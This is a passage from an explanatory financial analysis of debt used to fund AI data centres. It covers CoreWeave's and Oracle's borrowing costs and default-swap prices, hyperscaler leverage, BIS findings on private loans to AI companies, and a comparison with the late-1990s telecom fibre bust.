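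A guarantee can shift the lenders' loss back to the company. Suppose a company puts $200 million into a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows another $800 million to build a campus. If the campus turns out to be worth only $500 million, the company loses its $200 million and the lenders lose $300 million. But if the company guaranteed that the campus would be worth at least $800 million, it must also cover the lenders' $300 million. Its total loss is then $500 million, the same as if it had built the campus with its own cash.

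Meta's guarantee on its Hyperion campus works similarly, but Meta could afford to pay. Nvidia's guarantee of rent in Ohio is riskier because Nvidia would probably have to pay when AI companies were short of money and buying fewer of its chips.

### What lenders charge

A company's borrowing cost is partly the general level of interest rates and partly compensation for the chance that it won't repay. The gap between a bond's yield and the yield on US government debt of similar length, called the spread, mostly measures the second part. So does the price of a credit default swap, a contract in which one party pays a yearly fee and the other covers the loss if a borrower defaults. Traders quote both in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 100 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year.

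| Debt | Measure | Date (2026) | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade companies, average | Spread | November | high 70s |
| Junk-rated companies, average | Spread | 13 October | 316 |
| Oracle | Five-year default swap | 4 December | 385 |
| CoreWeave | Five-year default swap | 12 October | 881 |
| Companies rated CCC | Spread | 13 October | 1,267 |

The investment-grade figure comes from Brill, the Oracle price from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, and the rest from MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). Rating firms consider junk-rated companies more likely to default, and CCC is a low grade even among junk ratings. The measures are not identical and their dates differ by up to nearly eight weeks, but the gaps between the figures are too wide for that to matter much.

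The price of a default swap gives a rough estimate of the chance of default. Traders commonly assume that lenders lose 60% of their money when a company defaults, so dividing the yearly price by 0.6 gives the yearly chance. That is about 15% for CoreWeave, or roughly even odds over five years, and about 6% for Oracle, or a little more than one in four over five years. The actual chances should be lower, because swap sellers charge extra for taking the risk.

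The October prices came during a sell-off. The cost of insuring US technology debt had reached a record, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026), and the worry was greatest about data centres that depend on future revenue. Interest rates were also rising, and the ten-year US government yield briefly passed 5.3% on 14 October after a bad inflation figure. But rising rates can't explain the increase in the price of CoreWeave's default swaps, which was about 547 basis points at the end of June.

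### CoreWeave

CoreWeave's debt was $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By the end of September it had risen to about $46.9 billion, according to the balance sheet in CoreWeave's results. Interest cost the company $846 million in the third quarter, and it expects to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

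The fourth-quarter revenue and income below are what remains of CoreWeave's full-year forecast after the first three quarters.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Fourth quarter 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($m) | 2,575 | 3,661 | 4,690–4,990 |
| Adjusted operating income ($m) | about 130 | about 380 | 740–840 |
| Net interest ($m) | 640 | 846 | 1,050–1,150 |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 25% | 23% | about 23% |
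| Adjusted operating income ÷ interest | 0.2 | 0.45 | about 0.7 |

The last row is improving quickly, and at that pace operating income would cover interest sometime in 2027. But CoreWeave would reach that point only if it kept its higher prices, and interest is growing almost as fast as revenue. A 10% cut in its average price would eliminate more than half of the fourth quarter's adjusted operating income. Its long contracts would delay such a cut but not prevent it.

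CoreWeave can pay its interest for now because depreciation uses no cash. If depreciation took 54% of revenue in the third quarter, as it did in the second, the business produced about $2.2 billion before depreciation and interest, and about $1.3 billion after interest. At that rate, repaying its $46.9 billion of debt would take almost nine years, while CoreWeave depreciates its chips over six. The comparison is too harsh because part of the debt paid for capacity that hadn't yet opened, but CoreWeave will also need to borrow more before that capacity is finished. It expects capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026.

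After its bonds fell in October, CoreWeave said its backlog more than supported all its debt. At the end of September, the backlog was $132.5 billion, 2.8 times the debt. But only part of that revenue would be available to lenders. CoreWeave kept about 52% of its revenue before depreciation in the second quarter, and at that rate the whole backlog would yield about $69 billion. Repaying the existing debt would leave $22 billion. Interest at the fourth quarter's rate would use that up in five years, not counting the cost of the chips that CoreWeave still has to buy for many of the contracts.

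#### Two prices for the same company

In April CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of bonds paying 9.75% interest. By 14 October they traded at 81 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price gets $9.75 a year for each $81 invested, or 12%. If CoreWeave repays in full in five years, the buyer also gains $19, which raises the yield to about 15.5% a year.

When CoreWeave's bonds fall in price, the interest it pays on them doesn't change, but it has to offer a higher rate to sell new ones. Replacing $10 billion of debt at 9.75% with debt at 15% would add $525 million a year to its interest bill. Its third-quarter operating income was equivalent to about $830 million a year. David Royal of the investment firm Thrivent told MarketWatch that many such companies borrow for relatively short periods and can't refinance at 15%. Phillips and Peck's *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (2026) reports a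 similar point from John Atkins of the data firm PitchBook. It also quotes Intrator telling staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally".

In November CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027. Instead, it was preparing a loan tied to customer contracts at an expected rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half what its bonds yielded. Lenders were willing to accept the lower rate because the loan gives them a claim on payments from particular customers. Holders of ordinary CoreWeave bonds get whatever remains after those lenders are paid.

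Borrowing against its contracts is a sensible way for CoreWeave to keep growing. At 7.25% interest, the reference chip's five-year payments would be about $7,860 and the cover at $2.35 would be 1.4, compared with 1.15 at 15%. But each new contract-backed loan puts another group of lenders ahead of the bondholders, so the bonds become riskier as CoreWeave moves its best contracts into these cheaper loans. Share sales and customer prepayments don't have this drawback. CoreWeave has set up a programme to sell up to 35 million shares, although its shares fell by about 15% on 14 October alone.

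### Oracle

Oracle has a large, profitable software business, but it has borrowed more than investors used to consider safe. Its total debt was $125.3 billion, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026), and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion in the first quarter of its financial year, after $28.5 billion of capital expenditure. Oracle's managers don't expect free cash flow to turn positive until the second half of the 2028 financial year.

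The spread on Oracle's five-year credit default swaps reached a record 384.87 basis points on 4 December, according to Markit data quoted in 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026). Oracle's shares fell 7.8% that day after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, according to BriefTea. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, above the 8.13% average for junk bonds in mid-October, though S&P still rated the company one notch above junk.

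That rate matters because Oracle's margin on renting out AI chips is thin. At the 14% gross margin in its internal documents, the reference chip would rent for $1.92 and earn about 7% a year. Borrowing at 8.47% to earn 7% lowers the owner's return, whereas borrowing at 10% raises it if the chip earns 16%. With 80% debt repaid over five years, the cover would be 1.02 and the owner would earn less than 3% a year on its own money. At the 30% margin that Oracle has promised, the same debt would be very profitable. The calculation applies only to new borrowing, since Oracle sold many of its older bonds at lower rates, but Oracle still has a great deal to build.

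Oracle also has data-centre leases that have not begun and don't appear in its debt, which 中财网 puts at $288 billion. If they ran for 15 years on average, the rent would be about $19 billion a year. OpenAI's contract covers only about five years, so around $190 billion of the rent would come due after it ended. Oracle would be in serious trouble if OpenAI failed or declined to renew, unless other customers wanted the buildings.

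### The largest companies

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have much more income relative to their debts than CoreWeave does. Brill writes that hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have grown by $323 billion. That is about $1.13 of new debt for each new dollar of yearly earnings. CoreWeave has about $5.40 of total debt for each dollar of yearly earnings on the same measure, using the depreciation estimate above.

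The measure makes every company that owns AI chips look financially stronger than it is, because it leaves out depreciation and the chips have to be replaced. Even so, Amazon is unlikely to end up in CoreWeave's position. It sold about $99 billion of bonds in 2026. At an assumed 6.5%, the interest would be about $6.4 billion a year, or 9% of AWS's operating income at the third quarter's pace, without counting Amazon's other earnings. If AI demand fell short, Amazon could cancel server orders and still pay its lenders. Its shareholders would bear the loss through lower profits and a lower return on capital.

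Even so, according to Brill, lenders increasingly want faster repayment, stronger leases and finished data centres instead of building sites. He argues that the main danger is building ahead of demand, whether or not the hyperscalers can pay their debts. Average investment-grade spreads have hardly changed so far, but heavy borrowing by the strongest companies may leave less money for weaker ones that have to refinance in the same market.

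### Do lenders and shareholders agree about AI?

Aldasoro and colleagues compared private loans to AI companies with those to other companies in a January 2026 *BIS Bulletin*. Investment funds negotiate these loans directly with borrowers and usually hold them until they are repaid. Outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8% of all such lending. The economists estimated that these loans could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

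| | AI-related companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Interest above the base rate | 6.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Time to repayment | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Loans with collateral | 46% | 48% |
| Average loan | $169m | $90m |

The difference in interest stayed insignificant after the economists allowed for the size, length and security of the loans and the age and location of the borrowers. Lenders therefore seemed to think AI companies were about as risky as others who borrowed this way. Shareholders were paying prices that made sense only if AI companies earned exceptional profits. The economists concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future earnings.

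Lenders can reasonably charge AI companies the same rates as other companies only if AI companies can do much better without also being more likely to do much worse. Suppose an ordinary company and an AI company each owe $40. The ordinary company will be worth $80 or $120, with equal odds, and the AI company will be worth $80 or $400. The AI company's shares should cost far more, but both lenders will get their $40 back and should charge the same. If the AI company might be worth $10 instead of $80, its lender could lose $30 and should charge more. It is hard to believe that companies renting out chips have no such added risk, given that one-year H100 rents fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025.

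The loans went to private businesses that PitchBook classes under AI, big data or cloud technology, many of which own no AI chips, while the high share prices belong mostly to large listed companies. Comparing the two gives a reason for suspicion, but it can't establish that any particular loan is mispriced.

Since then, investors in publicly traded debt have begun to distinguish between AI borrowers, as the prices of CoreWeave's and Oracle's debt show. In the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026), half of the market contacts surveyed in the spring named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 30% the previous autumn.

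The economists were not very worried about the wider damage. They estimated spending on data centres and on factories for chips and other computing equipment at about 1% of US GDP in mid-2025, similar to the American shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in computing investment during the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were more than five times as large.

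Those figures are already out of date. The four largest companies alone expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, more than 2% of US GDP, though part of that will be spent abroad or on other things. AI investment is now probably comparable with the dot-com boom. The economists found that GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier booms, and that the sharpest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was fairly small.

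### The telecom boom of the late 1990s

During the dot-com boom, companies raced to build networks. After the United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, they borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the country and under the oceans. Internet traffic was doubling roughly once a year, far too slowly to fill the cables, though the industry often repeated that it was doubling about every hundred days.

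New equipment made the surplus worse by sending many colours of light down one fibre, which let existing cables carry far more data. Since sending traffic through an existing cable costs little, owners with empty fibre cut their prices steeply to win business, but their debts stayed the same. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, a much larger carrier, followed in July with what was then the biggest bankruptcy in American history, after admitting that it had hidden running costs by recording them as capital expenditure. Lucent and Nortel, which had lent customers the money to buy their network equipment, also lost heavily.

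AI infrastructure fits this story well in several ways. Like the carriers, neoclouds borrow against revenue that hasn't arrived and would have no other business to support them if it didn't. Chip rents can fall a long way, as fibre prices did, before owners switch the chips off. New chip generations and better software let existing data centres do more, as the new optical equipment did for existing fibre. Suppliers are again helping to finance their own sales, most visibly Nvidia, which in August 2026 announced a plan to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with four investment firms.

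The comparison with telecom is weaker in other ways. Most of the fibre was unused when the carriers failed, while AI chips that have power are largely rented out, and some customers have had to wait for capacity. The companies doing most of the building are also very profitable and could lose a lot of money without defaulting. A telecom-style wave of bankruptcies is therefore plausible among neoclouds and developers but unlikely among the largest hyperscalers. The shortage could still turn into a surplus as the capacity ordered during it arrives over the next few years.

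The biggest difference is how long the assets last. The unused cables eventually became useful as homes got broadband and people began watching video online, and new owners that had bought them cheaply from failed companies benefited. Suppose $40,000 of fibre earns nothing for five years and then $8,000 a year for twenty. At a 10% required return, that income is worth about $42,000 on the day the cable is laid, so even the first owner would earn slightly more than 10% a year if it could survive the first five years. The telecom carriers couldn't survive that long without the income because they had debts to pay.

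Owners of AI chips can't wait that long. If the reference chip stands idle for three years and then earns its full $10,950 a year for three more, that income is worth only about $20,000 at the start, and a three-year-old chip would probably earn less than that. Buildings, grid connections and cooling systems are more like the cables, but Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate implies that they make up only about a third of the cost of an AI campus. Someone who bought fibre out of bankruptcy in 2003 could wait for online video to arrive, but a buyer of three-year-old chips out of bankruptcy has perhaps three to five years to find customers for them.
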